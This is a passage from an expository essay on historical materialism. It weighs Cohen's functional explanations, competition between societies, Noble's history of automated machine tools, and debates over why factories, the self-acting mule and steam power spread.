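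Cohen describes something similar among landowners as feudalism declined. Landlords who had borrowed from the rising middle class lost their estates when they could not repay. Others began to run their land on capitalist lines because they feared the same fate. This plausibly explains how capitalism spread once land and credit had become matters of business, but not how they became so. It is therefore open to the objection that Gray and Wood made to Cohen's general theory.

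Cohen named his third elaboration after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals' organs change with use and that offspring inherit the changes. A society might likewise adapt an institution by putting it to new uses, without planning the change and without any competition. Christianity has supported very different social orders, partly because a shift of emphasis can change what a doctrine implies. Property relations can change in this way too. A lord might accept money in place of a few days' work each year, and after several generations the tenants would be producing for a market. But new uses don't always change institutions in the same direction. In much of eastern Europe, lords who sold more grain demanded more unpaid labour from their peasants. We would still need to know why use should change property relations in whatever way best promotes growth.

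The fourth elaboration, self-deception, is a variety of the purposive kind in which people respond to the benefits of an arrangement without fully admitting this to themselves. Members of a ruling class, for example, may sincerely believe the ideas that suit them. Cohen finds self-deception relevant to ideology but thinks it would be a fanciful explanation of the size of factories. It explains how a class comes to feel justified in ruling, and so perhaps why it keeps power, but not how a society finds more productive relations.

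### Rivalry between societies as the filter

The Darwinian elaboration looks more promising if it is applied to whole societies instead of firms. The philosopher Christopher Bertram applied it this way in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990). He noted that the classical accounts describe each society as producing its own transition to the next stage, although Marxists knew that techniques and institutions spread between societies.

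Rivalry between societies could be the mechanism that Cohen lacked. Suppose that production relations differ from place to place, for whatever reason. Societies whose relations help the productive forces to grow become richer, so they can pay for stronger armies and sell cheaper goods. Their rivals may be conquered, become dependent on them, or copy their institutions to avoid these outcomes. Over time, more of the world lives under relations that suit the level the forces have reached.

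Small differences in growth would be enough if they lasted. Suppose two countries start with equal populations and equal incomes, and income per head grows by 1% a year in one and 0.2% in the other. After 200 years, income per head has multiplied by about 7.3 in the first country and about 1.5 in the second. If their populations are still equal and each spends the same share of its income on its army, the first spends nearly five times as much.

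A society can also change its relations under this pressure without being conquered outright. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the Prussian government issued an edict to end hereditary serfdom, as part of reforms to restore the state's strength. Because the government chose this deliberately, rivalry between societies can combine Cohen's Darwinian and purposive elaborations.

The sociologist Alan Carling developed a selection version of historical materialism at about the same time. He separated the question of how capitalist relations began from why they spread. He could accept much of Brenner's account of their origin, in which struggles between lords and peasants ended differently in different places. Feudal Europe was politically divided, so it produced many local outcomes, and Carling thought it likely that one of them would sooner or later be capitalist. Competition would then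 favour that one because it was more productive. The productive forces need not explain why capitalism first appeared in England, but they would help to explain why it spread beyond England.

This version answers several objections to Cohen. Pressure from abroad can break up the old order, so the version does not need a class at home with the power to introduce new relations of production. Levine and Wright doubted that such a class would always exist. The version also weakens Gray's point about command economies, since the Soviet state had to match the weapons of richer rivals even if its factories faced no competition at home. And it does not require anyone to care about the growth of the productive forces.

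But the selection account gives up the claim that each society adapts from within. A society without dangerous rivals could indefinitely keep relations of production that hold back its productive forces, however much its members would gain from changing them. If one society came to rule the whole world, selection between societies would stop, and the theory would give no reason to expect further adaptation. The premises of Cohen's original argument do not depend on whether a society has rivals.

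The selection version also explains less about particular cases, as with Cohen's industry of firms that expanded by chance. He is right that, in his story of the prophet, its need for a religion was not why the surviving community adopted one. But every surviving community is religious because those without a religion perished. By the same reasoning, the productivity of capitalism could explain why most societies are capitalist without explaining why any one society first became capitalist.

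People may also benefit less than Cohen expected. Under selection, a society adopts new relations of production because it would otherwise lose to its rivals, and its members might prefer that none of the rivals had changed. Even if output grows, the increase may go to the army.

Elster's doubts about biological analogies apply here too. He argues that social environments usually change too quickly for institutions to adapt. Selection among societies is slow, since wars that destroy a state are rare and there are far fewer states than firms. By the time an arrangement has spread, the productive forces may have reached a level that favours a different one. Dafoe later tried to specify the conditions under which such selection is effective.

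Rivalry between states may also reward things other than growth, such as military strength. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves until no independent Polish state remained. Poland's lords relied heavily on serf labour, which Marxists would expect to hold back production, but serfdom was also widespread in the three countries that divided Poland. Their more obvious advantages were stronger central governments and larger standing armies, while Poland's nobles had kept their king weak and his army small.

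## Noble's history of automatic machine tools

Cohen's theory and the version based on rivalry between societies both start from growing productive forces and explain which production relations will suit them. Historians of the labour process ask how the machines came to take their form, and usually answer that managers choose machines partly to gain control over workers.

The field owes most to Harry Braverman, an American socialist who worked as a coppersmith before he became a publisher. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts from Marx's point that an employer who hires a worker for a day buys her time, but not a fixed amount of work. If only the craftsman knows how to do a job and how long it should take, he can largely set his own pace. Braverman argued that managers therefore separate planning from doing. They gather the knowledge of the craft in an office and send back instructions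 that lower-paid, less skilled workers can follow. His main evidence came from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" and openly recommended moving all possible brain work out of the shop.

Braverman counted automatic machine tools as a clear case. A machinist used to read the drawing, plan the cuts and make them, but with these tools a programmer in an office could do the planning. But a machine can suit managers without their having chosen it for that reason. To show that they did, someone has to find a workable alternative and explain why it wasn't adopted. The historian David Noble (2011) tried to do this in *Forces of Production*, which was first published in 1984 and takes its title from Marx's term.

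### Two ways to make a tape

Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines cut metal into parts. By the 1940s, a manufacturer who needed huge numbers of one part could build a machine that made only that part. Shops that made small batches of many different parts needed a general machine that followed a program stored on tape, so that they could switch jobs by changing the tape. Engineers found two ways to produce the tape.

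Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated the method called record-playback in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand, reading the blueprint and working the controls as usual. Small generators turned the machine's movements into electrical signals, which a recorder stored on magnetic tape. On playback, the signals drove motors that repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. For a curved surface, the machinist could run a stylus over a template of the shape and record the stylus's path.

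With numerical control, a programmer in an office can make the tape without anyone cutting a part first. The programmer describes the part in numbers taken from the blueprint, works out every movement of the tool, and codes these instructions. A computer usually fills in the points between them. The programmer has to specify in numbers what a machinist judges by sight, sound and touch.

Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which was controlled by punched cards that workers prepared from a pattern drawn on squared paper. He compares record-playback to the later player piano, whose makers recorded a musician at the keyboard. Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, used the same image for his novel *Player Piano*.

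Neither record-playback nor numerical control was designed to protect machinists' jobs. Holmes's superior at GE called record-playback a "multiplier" for the few best machinists, which would let the company hire lower-paid workers to run the machines. The methods differed in who could write the programs. Machinists could make recordings with the skills they already had, so their union could claim the work, while managers could describe numerical programming as a new job outside the union's jurisdiction.

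Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found some evidence that this mattered when he studied automatic machines in Britain in 1968. He found that machinists kept control of the work and their old pay scale only where shops used record-playback or other manual ways of programming. But he found just six record-playback machines, and he expected firms to eventually move the decisions into the planning department.

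### The Air Force's money

The US Air Force began to fund numerical control in 1949, after a manufacturer named John Parsons persuaded it that the idea would work. The Air Force wanted lighter frames for its fighters, which required cutting complicated shapes to very close tolerances. Parsons brought in engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where colleagues were building Whirlwind, an early digital computer. The MIT group reshaped the project to fit the work on Whirlwind and had pushed Parsons out by 1951. They demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in September 1952.

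Thomas Edwards, the engineer who monitored the project for the Air Force, thought the MIT staff were solving the problem the hard way. In September 1951 he told them that recording movements would be cheaper for machine tools, because it needed no high-speed computer and the first part could be cut while the tape was being made. He reported to his superior that they were "naturally convinced" that there was only one way to store information. He later left the Air Force in frustration.

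Manufacturers were not eager either. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the first commercial systems, recalled that MIT's work had not convinced a single aerospace company to risk its own money. So in 1955 the Air Force changed its orders for large milling machines from older controls to numerical control. It paid for 63 new machines and the conversion of 42 existing ones, installed them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Only three numerical control systems existed at the time. Rosenberg estimated that the program brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. He also estimated that APT, the standard programming language that MIT and the aircraft companies developed for these machines, cost $33 million or perhaps twice that, some of which was private money.

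After that, machine tool builders that had held back for years rushed into numerical control. Whatever explains its success, customers comparing prices in an open market did not launch it.

### Why General Electric gave up record-playback

GE sold one record-playback system, to the machine tool builder Giddings and Lewis, which soon arranged to make the tapes by computer instead. The people involved gave Noble two kinds of explanation.

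One kind of explanation is commercial. Holmes recalled that the equipment was unfinished, contained some 200 electronic tubes and frightened the manufacturing people who came to see it. GE sold controls only to the builders of machine tools, who disliked innovations that made their existing designs obsolete, so the small shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. Holmes had also spent a great deal of money, and he thought the company moved him to other work around 1950 to stop him spending more.

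The other kind concerns control. Earl Troup, of GE's industrial applications group, said that record-playback let the machinist set the machine's speed and the amount of output. Numerical control let managers set them instead, and he asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another GE engineer recalled that a steel company had asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were deciding how many rolls to finish in a day.

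Noble gives the second explanation more weight. He infers a connection between the project and the strike of 1946. In that strike, about 15,000 workers in Schenectady helped win a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour, and GE's managers resolved never to lose that way again. Holmes said that nobody told the union about the project, so it never became an issue.

The engineers were also recalling events from about thirty years earlier. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior, said GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949 because it had accepted a large order for numerical control. But MIT had no machine to show until 1952, and a GE representative was still recommending record-playback to the Air Force in 1951. Palmer may have been right about the reason and wrong about the date, but his testimony is weak evidence of which motive came first. Troup's remark is stronger evidence because he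 was defending the motive that Noble criticises.

### What Noble claims

Noble objects to what he calls the Darwinian view of technology, in which engineers discard unsound ideas, businessmen discard unprofitable ones, and the market ruins any businessman who chooses badly. If that view were true, the surviving machine would be the best one.

1. By the late 1940s there was more than one workable way to automate machine tools.
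2. Nobody compared them fairly. Numerical control had years of public money in which to become practical, while record-playback had to prove itself at once.
3. The choice followed the Air Force's requirements, managers' wish to control production, and engineers' preference for formal methods that removed human error.
4. Investment in the chosen method then made the alternatives look less and less realistic.
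5. So the design of the machine reflects the power and ideas of the people who chose it.

Noble accepts "the very real constraints of energy and matter" and argues that people choose within them. He does not say that record-playback would have freed workers, and he describes his thoughts about where it might have led as speculation. He says the machine matters mainly for what its rejection reveals about American society.

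If Noble is right, production relations help decide which productive forces a society has, which poses some difficulty for Cohen's primacy thesis. But Noble describes a choice between two methods within capitalism, and Cohen could reply that either would have raised output.

### Parts that no machinist could cut

In its original form, record-playback could store only movements that a person had made or a template had guided, and more money would not have removed that limit. The Air Force wanted machines that moved the cutter and the metal along five axes at once, and a machinist cannot turn five controls together. GE demonstrated record-playback on a two-axis lathe, and its engineers did not convince visitors that they could manage three axes without losing accuracy. The motors also introduced errors during recording and added more during playback.

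Templates might have solved part of the problem. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract by proposing a record-playback system that used templates to make the tapes. Before finishing the machine, Giddings and Lewis decided to have a computer produce the tapes from numbers instead, and it demonstrated that version to the Air Force in 1955. As a result, nobody found out whether record-playback could have met Lockheed's requirement.

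The requirement was partly a choice. Noble notes that the Air Force wanted heavily equipped planes with small engines, and so had to save weight in the frame. The Soviet air force, in the same arms race, used bigger engines and simpler planes, which did not need such elaborate machining. His figures, from the MIT engineer Leon Trilling, give the Soviet MiG-19 a thrust of 0.70 times its weight, against 0.38 for the American F-86. The comparison is unfair to the Americans, since the F-86 design was several years older, but the two countries' machining needs still differed.

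For ordinary metalworking, the case for record-playback is better. Noble says that machinists could already make more than 90 percent of what the industry needed. David Gossard, an engineer who later developed a way of programming by simulated cutting on a screen, estimated that 80 percent of uses outside aerospace needed no more than two axes moving together and a third axis that the program could set. Both men favoured the method, but even if their estimates were too high, a large market remained. Noble also asks the more telling question of why record-playback did not survive there as a supplement to numerical control.

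Noble answers by pointing to repeated failures. The machine tool firm Gisholt built a record-playback lathe in the 1950s and praised its ease of use. Another firm, Warner and Swasey, sold a lathe that remembered the operator's cuts, and trade visitors admired it at the 1960 exposition in Chicago. Both firms had given up the approach by about 1965. But business trouble contributed too. Gisholt's inventor died, the industry fell into a slump, and Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt. Warner and Swasey's managers doubted they could service the electronics.

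Industrial robots are harder for Noble's argument to explain. The first industrial robot, which Unimation built in 1958, used record-playback. A worker guided the arm through welding or painting a part, and the arm then repeated the movements. Unimation's founder, Joseph Engelberger, had considered numerical control but found it too expensive and too difficult. Managers complained that workers would program the robots to go slowly, but they bought the robots anyway. So managers would accept programming on the shop floor when the alternative was expensive and difficult enough. Their wish for control seems to have mattered most where numerical control already worked and someone else had paid to develop it.

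### The Lynn experiment

GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, bought numerically controlled lathes expecting that almost anyone could run them, so it paid their operators less than other lathe operators. The operators objected that they still had to adjust for worn tools and rough castings. In January 1965 the whole plant went on strike for 28 days and won the operators the higher rate.

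Managers kept trying to run the machines from the office. They judged performance by "tape time", the share of the day when the tape controlled the machine, and aimed for 80 percent. Operators used the override controls to slow the cutting, sometimes to save a part and sometimes to set their own pace. Some said that if the company treated them as button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers. By 1968 the area with the most advanced machines had the most scrap, the highest staff turnover and the lowest productivity in the plant.

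A group of managers concluded that the trouble came from how the company had designed the jobs, and proposed what they called the Pilot Program. When they presented it to the union, one of them asked, "Should we make the hourly people button-pushers or responsible people?" This supports Noble on an important point, since it shows that GE's own managers thought the machine could be used either way.

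The program began in autumn 1968 with seven lathes, 21 operators and three lead workers, spread over three shifts. It had no foreman. The operators got a 10 percent bonus and took on duties that had belonged to planners, inspectors and maintenance staff, such as correcting tapes and diagnosing faults. GE taught them the basics of numerical control but not how to write programs.

In interviews in March 1969, some managers reported better quality and less deliberate slowness, while others saw no improvement and wanted a tough foreman. A national strike against GE later that year stopped the program for 101 days. Supervisors ran the machines during the strike and produced a quarter of a million dollars of faulty work that had to be fixed. In June 1970 the operators also took over scheduling and paperwork, and Noble reports that output and machine use rose immediately. The program's manager calculated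 a net saving of $190,000 for 1970.

In 1971 the plant extended the program to all the operators in the numerical control area, about 60 people. GE's headquarters was uneasy. One corporate official asked what it would mean in the long run to hand managers' responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant". At a review in July 1972 the company said that labour costs, machine use and quality had not improved, but granted that there were far fewer grievances and that workers' attitudes were better. The union replied that GE was still measuring tape time and ignoring how badly its own staff scheduled the work. It wanted the program and the bonus extended to the conventional machines in the same building. GE refused, and the program ended after about five years and eight managers.

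Nobody can now say whether the program saved money. GE had promised to keep records but kept poor ones, and the plant was changing its products during the trial. A General Motors executive who visited in June 1972 was impressed by the reduced scrap, but noted that GE could not prove its savings because it had never set a baseline. He also saw absenteeism rising. There is clearer evidence that operators could take over much of the running of these machines, and that the question of who held authority troubled senior managers independently of the figures. But a group of managers had proposed the program, so "managers' wish for control" oversimplifies what GE wanted.

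### What the critics said

Most academic reviewers liked *Forces of Production*. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, also describes the harshest review, which the labour historian David Brody wrote in *Science*. Brody agreed that control of the shop floor mattered, but he called Noble's approach dogmatic and thought the military and corporate managers wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the book but found it careless about chronology and dismissive of economic explanations.

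Brody's point deserves attention despite his tone. If the Air Force was ready to pay for numerical control because it needed complicated parts, the machine would probably have succeeded even if managers had trusted their machinists. Managers' wish for control would then be needed only to explain why nobody kept record-playback going for simpler work. Noble tends to treat the military, managers and engineers as a single force, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

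The journalist James Fallows gave the book an enthusiastic review in The New York Review of Books in September 1984. In the 20 December issue he called it, more coolly, a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated". He praised the history of the machines but was not persuaded that automation "almost inevitably" oppresses workers and strips them of skill. Noble would have denied holding that view. He says in his preface that he does not want to replace one technological determinism with another, although his gloomier chapters are easy to misread that way.

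Fallows was answering a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a company that supplied computer systems to tool and die makers. Kuttner wrote that Noble had studied the wrong users. He cited a trade association's estimate that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small orders to customers' designs, and said that large aerospace installations made up less than 10 percent. Most job shops had under fifty employees. In his experience, the change to the new machines succeeded only when an experienced machinist was in charge of both programming and cutting. He called this the opposite of deskilling, "from bee to architect", after Marx's remark that an architect, unlike a bee, plans a building before he raises it.

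Fallows replied with a 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist*, which found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of all machine tools and 60 percent of the numerically controlled ones. These figures rule out Kuttner's picture of a technology found mainly in tiny firms, but they don't fully support Noble either, because large plants had no more than their proportional share and smaller plants had the other 40 percent. Fallows added that the smallest shops were gaining ground as prices fell, so Kuttner's account might become more typical.

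Kuttner was also writing about the 1980s. His letter is good evidence that skilled people could use numerical control to their advantage once it was cheap, but it does little to explain why the Air Force, MIT and GE backed it in the 1950s, when small shops could not afford it.

### The machine or its use

Researchers later studied who wrote the programs in factories. Gert Hartmann, Arndt Sorge and colleagues (1983) compared British and West German firms that used computerised machine tools. German firms more often left programming to operators and foremen, while British firms more often gave it to a separate department. Maryellen Kelley (1990) surveyed plants in the United States and found that operators there sometimes programmed the machines too, especially in small plants. According to course notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Norwegian law required firms to involve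 unions when they introduced new technology, and every operator at one Norwegian factory trained as a programmer.

These findings count against Braverman if he meant that managers always take planning away from the shop floor. They confirm Noble's view that people had a choice. But if British and German firms could organise the work so differently around similar machines, the machine did not determine how it was used, and that was the choice that mattered to workers. The Lynn case supports the same conclusion.

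Noble can answer that early designs made one use much harder than the other. APT ran on the largest computers available, and its first programmers were professional mathematicians. When the aircraft industry set its standards in the late 1950s, critics from the electrical industry objected that tapes in the proposed format had to be prepared by computer and were hard for people to read. The aircraft industry's committee went ahead anyway. It also declined to back a programming system for smaller computers by name, although its own report had recommended paying for one. A machinist in 1960 therefore could not easily have written a program for such a machine, even if his employer had allowed it.

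This answer is convincing for the first decades. It also suggests that the effect wore off once small, cheap computers could be built into the machines, because operators could then write programs at the machine. It is more accurate to say that the early design made shop-floor programming expensive until electronics became cheap than to say, as Noble does, that social power became "embedded" in the technology.

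Even in the period when programming was expensive, there were exceptions, and the best documented is at the Ford Motor Company. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn, Michigan, worked out a simple way to program straight cuts. He taught it to two machinists in a few hours. They made tapes for three typical parts in a quarter of the time Ford's programming office needed, and at a fifth of the cost. Ford used his method for all such work in the shop for about eighteen months. Then, as contract talks approached, the auto workers' union asked for its members to keep the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method.

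This is Noble's clearest example of managers paying for control. If Kuhn's figures are right, Ford went back to spending five times as much on each tape to keep the work away from the union, and a company with tougher competitors might not have been able to afford that. But the evidence comes from Kuhn, who was still angry about the episode in 1982, and it concerns only three parts. It also shows nothing about the design of the machines, since the same ones ran on both kinds of tape.

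## Whether competition rewards productivity, profit or control

Noble rejected the Darwinian view that the market leaves only the best machine. That view assumes that the firm that produces the most from its workers and materials also earns the most, which is not always true.

One technique is more productive than another if it yields more output from the same hours of work and the same materials. It is more profitable if it leaves the owner more money after wages and other costs. It gives the owner more control if the owner can more easily set the pace of work or replace people who refuse to follow it.

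### Two ways to make cloth

Suppose a workshop can make cloth in either of two ways. Each takes 10 hours of work and $20 in yarn and other costs. Method A needs skilled weavers and yields cloth worth $100. The weavers are hard to replace, so they can insist on $50 in wages. Method B yields only $90 worth of the same cloth, but anyone can learn it in a week, so the owner pays $35.

| | Method A | Method B | Method B with a union |
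|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $90 | $90 |
| Wages | $50 | $35 | $50 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $30 | $35 | $20 |

Method A is more productive, but method B is more profitable. Cloth that sells for a dollar costs 61 cents to make with B and 70 cents with A, so an owner who uses B can also undercut one who uses A. If a union then secures $50 in wages under either method, B's profit falls to $20 and A becomes more profitable, although the looms are the same. The owner prefers B whenever it saves more in wages than the $10 of output it loses.

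The technique that spreads under competition depends partly on how strong the workers' position is. A market can spread a technique that makes worse use of people's time. This is a problem for anyone who explains the growth of productive power by competition rather than by human rationality, as Cohen did.

Bargaining power decides which method wins when the two are close in productivity, but a far more productive method wins whichever side is stronger. If nobody will work 10 hours for less than $30, method B can save at most $20 in wages compared with A, so it can't be more profitable than A if it yields less than $80 worth of cloth.

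The owner and the weavers could also both do better with method A than with method B, because A leaves $80 to divide after other costs and B leaves only $70. If the weavers offered to use A for $44, the owner would make $36 and they would earn more than B's workers do. But they would have to promise not to ask for $50 again once the owner had committed to A, and he has little reason to believe them. This bargain is more likely where a court or a trusted union can hold both sides to it.

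Cohen could also point out that his theory concerns growth, and that B's owner has more profit to invest. If output grows by 3% a year in workshops that use B and by 2.5% in those that use A, B's output starts lower but overtakes A's after 22 years. That would support his conclusion in some cases, but only if owners invest the extra profit and the investment raises productivity.

### Why factories replaced cottages

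Before factories, much of the English textile industry relied on the home workers Marx described, who were paid by the piece to spin or weave for merchants. In *What Do Bosses Do?*, the American economist Stephen Marglin (1974) argued that employers divided up the work, and later moved it into factories, because this gave them a larger share of the product. In his view, the changes did not at first produce more from the same inputs.

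Marglin's case depends on freedoms that home workers had and factory workers did not. Home workers decided when and how hard to work. Employers complained that they worked less when wages rose, but *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* points out that this is an ordinary preference for leisure. Some home workers also kept part of the merchant's yarn and sold it, which was a loss to the merchant but not to society, since someone still used the yarn. In a factory, an overseer can stop the theft and enforce longer hours. This lowers the employer's costs and increases the output of cloth, although workers produce no more per hour.

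Marglin's best evidence comes from trades where factories and cottages used the same equipment. Well into the nineteenth century, woollen spinners in both factories and cottages used the spinning jenny, a hand-turned machine with many spindles. Benjamin Gott, a major Yorkshire manufacturer, ran a factory for a quarter of a century without using power for spinning or weaving, and appears to have made a satisfactory profit. In cotton, some employers gathered handlooms into sheds, a few of which held 150 or 200 looms, long before a practical power loom existed.

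The historian David Landes answered him in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986). *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) compares the two arguments. Landes grants that employers wanted discipline, but he thinks this alone would have achieved little because cottage production was cheap. On his account, factories won once machines and engines let them make goods at a much lower cost. He says that even without forced labour, the first mills could have paid other workers enough to come and still made money.

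Estimates by the historian Stanley Chapman show why Landes was so confident. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took an Indian hand spinner more than 50,000 hours, while the power-assisted machines of the 1790s needed about 300. No plausible difference in wages could offset a gap that large.

The two explanations probably apply to different stages. Handloom sheds existed from the 1780s but never became the main way of weaving cotton. Supervision seems to have made them profitable enough to survive, but not enough to displace cottage weaving, which lasted until the power loom. The sheds may also have had advantages besides discipline. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that factories saved on transport, stocks of half-finished goods and spoiled work. These savings raise productivity even when the machines stay the same. The use of identical looms in sheds and cottages therefore rules out better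 looms as the explanation, but it does not by itself show that employers gained at their workers' expense.

Both sides can use the example of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered cotton mills historians often treat as the first modern factories. Andrew Ure, a nineteenth-century champion of the factory system, thought Arkwright's real achievement was to train people to work at the regular pace of machines. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had spun cotton with rollers decades earlier and failed. Marglin quotes letters from their backers' mill at Northampton, where in 1743 the managers seldom had enough workers to run all five machines and hung up handkerchiefs as prizes for the girls who spun most. He infers that poor discipline held them back more than technology did. But roller spinning depends on details such as the distance between the rollers, which has to suit the length of the fibres. No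 model of the Wyatt and Paul machine survives, so nobody can check whether they got these details right.

Berg adds stronger evidence against Landes. Arkwright's patented spinning machine of 1769 was small and turned by a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. A family could have used one at home. One historian she quotes suspects that Arkwright licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles because he feared home workers would copy it. Units that large made sense only in a mill with water power. By the time he lost the patent in 1785, people no longer thought of using the machine on a smaller scale. If this is right, the machine required a factory partly because of Arkwright's licensing terms.

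### Why workers did not employ themselves

In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) acknowledges a persistent objection to his argument, that if employers add nothing to production, workers should be able to set up on their own and undersell them. In the example above, weavers who ran method A themselves would pay $20 in costs and share $80, far more than any employer offers. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same point by asking what hold a capitalist has on a worker who can hunt where he pleases.

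Bruno Tinel (2013), in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*, describes Marglin's answer as a divide-and-conquer hypothesis, in which capitalists monopolise knowledge about production. A family that only spins one kind of thread doesn't learn how to buy wool, finish cloth or find customers. Berg thinks credit was a more basic cause. Home workers often owed money to the merchant who supplied them and could not easily take their work elsewhere, so they were not competing with him on equal terms.

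She does not think all merchants had this power. In mid-eighteenth-century Lancashire, merchants competed for spinners and weavers. She attributes the difference to the supply of labour. The East Midlands had more framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines, than it had work for, and merchants there drove very hard bargains. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, farming arrangements limited the number of people looking for textile work, and independent craftsmen survived well into the nineteenth century. Guild-like traditions in Coventry had the same effect for ribbon weavers. These trades differed in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that the winning form of organisation depends on bargaining power.

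Dividing up the work could also pay without raising output per person. In the 1760s the clergyman Josiah Tucker described a Birmingham workshop where a man stamped metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away. Together they made at least twice as many as the man could make alone. He earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child a penny or two, so the labour cost per button fell by almost half, while output per person stayed about the same. If we instead count the child's day by its wage, productivity nearly doubled, but Berg argues that the wage was too low because employers paid nothing extra for the children's dexterity.

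### The self-acting mule

Berg's main criticism of Marglin is that he ignored how machines changed relations between employers and workers. Marglin treated technology as an outside force that strengthened employers once the factory was in place, whereas Marx thought machines themselves were a means of control. Marx called machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes. In *Capital* he ranked the self-acting mule first among the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts.

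The mule was a spinning machine with a long carriage that rolled outwards, stretching and twisting hundreds of threads at once, and then rolled back as the thread wound onto the spindles. An engine could drive the carriage out, but the spinner had to push it back and guide the winding by hand, which took strength and judgement. Most mule spinners were men, and they organised early. During a strike in the mid-1820s, manufacturers asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that would do the whole cycle by itself. He patented one in 1825 and a better one in 1830. Ure wrote that the self-acting mule would "restore order among the industrious classes", and he expected employers to dismiss most of the men.

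William Lazonick (1979), in *Industrial relations and technical change*, found that this mostly did not happen in Lancashire. The spinner, now called a minder, kept charge of a pair of mules and of the younger workers who mended broken threads. He often hired these workers and paid them from his own earnings. By the late nineteenth century the minders had one of the strongest unions in Britain, and it had negotiated the lists that set their pay.

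Lazonick argues that employers found the arrangement useful because without the minders they would have needed someone else to recruit and supervise the assistants. The industry also consisted of many competing firms, so an employer who shut his mill to fight the union lost orders to mills that stayed open. Competition between owners thus made it more expensive for any one of them to seek control, the opposite of what Marx and Ure expected.

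The economic historian Tine Bruland (1982) argued in *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* that strikes prompted the invention of the self-acting mule and of machines for combing wool and printing calico. Her cases support Marx on the motives for invention, but they don't explain why mills bought the machines for the next half-century. By Chapman's estimates, the self-acting mule cut the time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from about 300 hours to 135, which gave mills good reason to buy it whether or not it helped them control workers.

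American employers sometimes got rid of mule spinners by changing the machine. In 1902 a New England mill superintendent told the visiting journalist T. M. Young that, after some trouble with the spinners, managers waited until the men had gone home one Saturday and had a roomful of mules smashed with sledgehammers. They installed ring frames, simpler machines that girls could run. This is one superintendent's boast, and ring frames also suited the coarser yarn that many American mills made. The story shows that a manager could want a machine because of who would run it, but not how often that was the deciding reason.

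### From water to steam

Andreas Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, examines a case in which the cheaper technology seems to have lost. British cotton mills first ran on water wheels, but most of the industry turned to steam between roughly 1825 and 1850. Malm's doctoral thesis, *Fossil Capital*, uses sources from the time to argue that water was still abundant and "consistently cheaper" than coal, contrary to the usual explanation that good rivers were running out. Malm's later book, in a passage quoted by Cassegard (2016), adds that water was at least as powerful, even and efficient as steam.

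Malm thinks owners chose steam because it gave them more power over workers. A water mill had to stand beside a suitable stretch of river, often in a remote valley, where the owner had to build houses and bring in families. If the workers went on strike or left, he could not quickly replace them. A steam mill could stand in Manchester, where there were always more people looking for work. Steam also suited the new limits on working hours. Water mills had made up for time lost to low rivers by working late, which factory laws increasingly prevented.

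Economic historians have several objections. The cost of water power in Britain as a whole matters less than the cost of another water mill near Manchester, where earlier mills already occupied the best sites. *Limited Waterpower Contributed to Rise of Steam Power in British 'Cottonopolis'* (Jonell et al., 2024) studied the rivers around the city and concluded that water shortages there did encourage the change to steam, even though most of the country had enough water. Running costs also leave out the production a mill loses when its wheel stops in a dry summer. Steam engines improved, and coal was cheap in Lancashire. Besides replaceable workers, towns offered mills advantages such as merchants, machine makers and short journeys to market.

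The local shortages weaken Malm's claim that water was available wherever the industry needed it. The objection about towns is harder to assess, because Malm and his critics agree that owners wanted to be there. Water may have been the cheaper source of power even where a water mill was more expensive to run overall. Suppose steam costs an owner £10 more than water in a given month, but a town site saves him £8 on housing and transport and £6 because his workers are easier to replace. He changes to steam, though neither saving alone would have been enough. The £8 is a gain in productivity, while the £6 comes out of his workers' pay. Deciding between Malm and his critics would require figures like these for real mills, but the sources on costs rarely separate the two kinds of saving.

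Malm has another argument that doesn't depend on wages. Engineers proposed large reservoirs that would have kept rivers flowing in dry months, but the mill owners along a river had to share the cost and agree on when to release the water. Those on the River Irwell, which flows into Manchester, planned such a scheme in the 1830s and carried out little of it. An owner who bought a steam engine did not need his neighbours' consent, so he might choose steam even if shared reservoirs would have given all of them cheaper power.

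## Competition as the mechanism behind determinism

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx explains the spread of new methods under capitalism by competition. A Lancashire mill owner who switched to steam did so for his own reasons, but he also changed what his rivals could afford to do. An owner who preferred the old method couldn't keep it for long if others sold the same goods more cheaply.

### How a cheaper method spreads

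Marx imagines a trade in which one worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article sells for a shilling, or 12 pence, and uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment. The capitalist pays the worker five shillings a day, which leaves a profit of one shilling. Then one capitalist finds a way to double the worker's output. To find buyers for twice as many articles, he lowers his price to tenpence, and his profit rises to three shillings.

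Marx adds that the extra gain vanishes once everyone uses the new method. We can also use his figures to work out what happens to a rival who refuses to change. The table gives the daily result for one worker, and its last row uses ninepence, the value Marx assigns to an article made by the new method.

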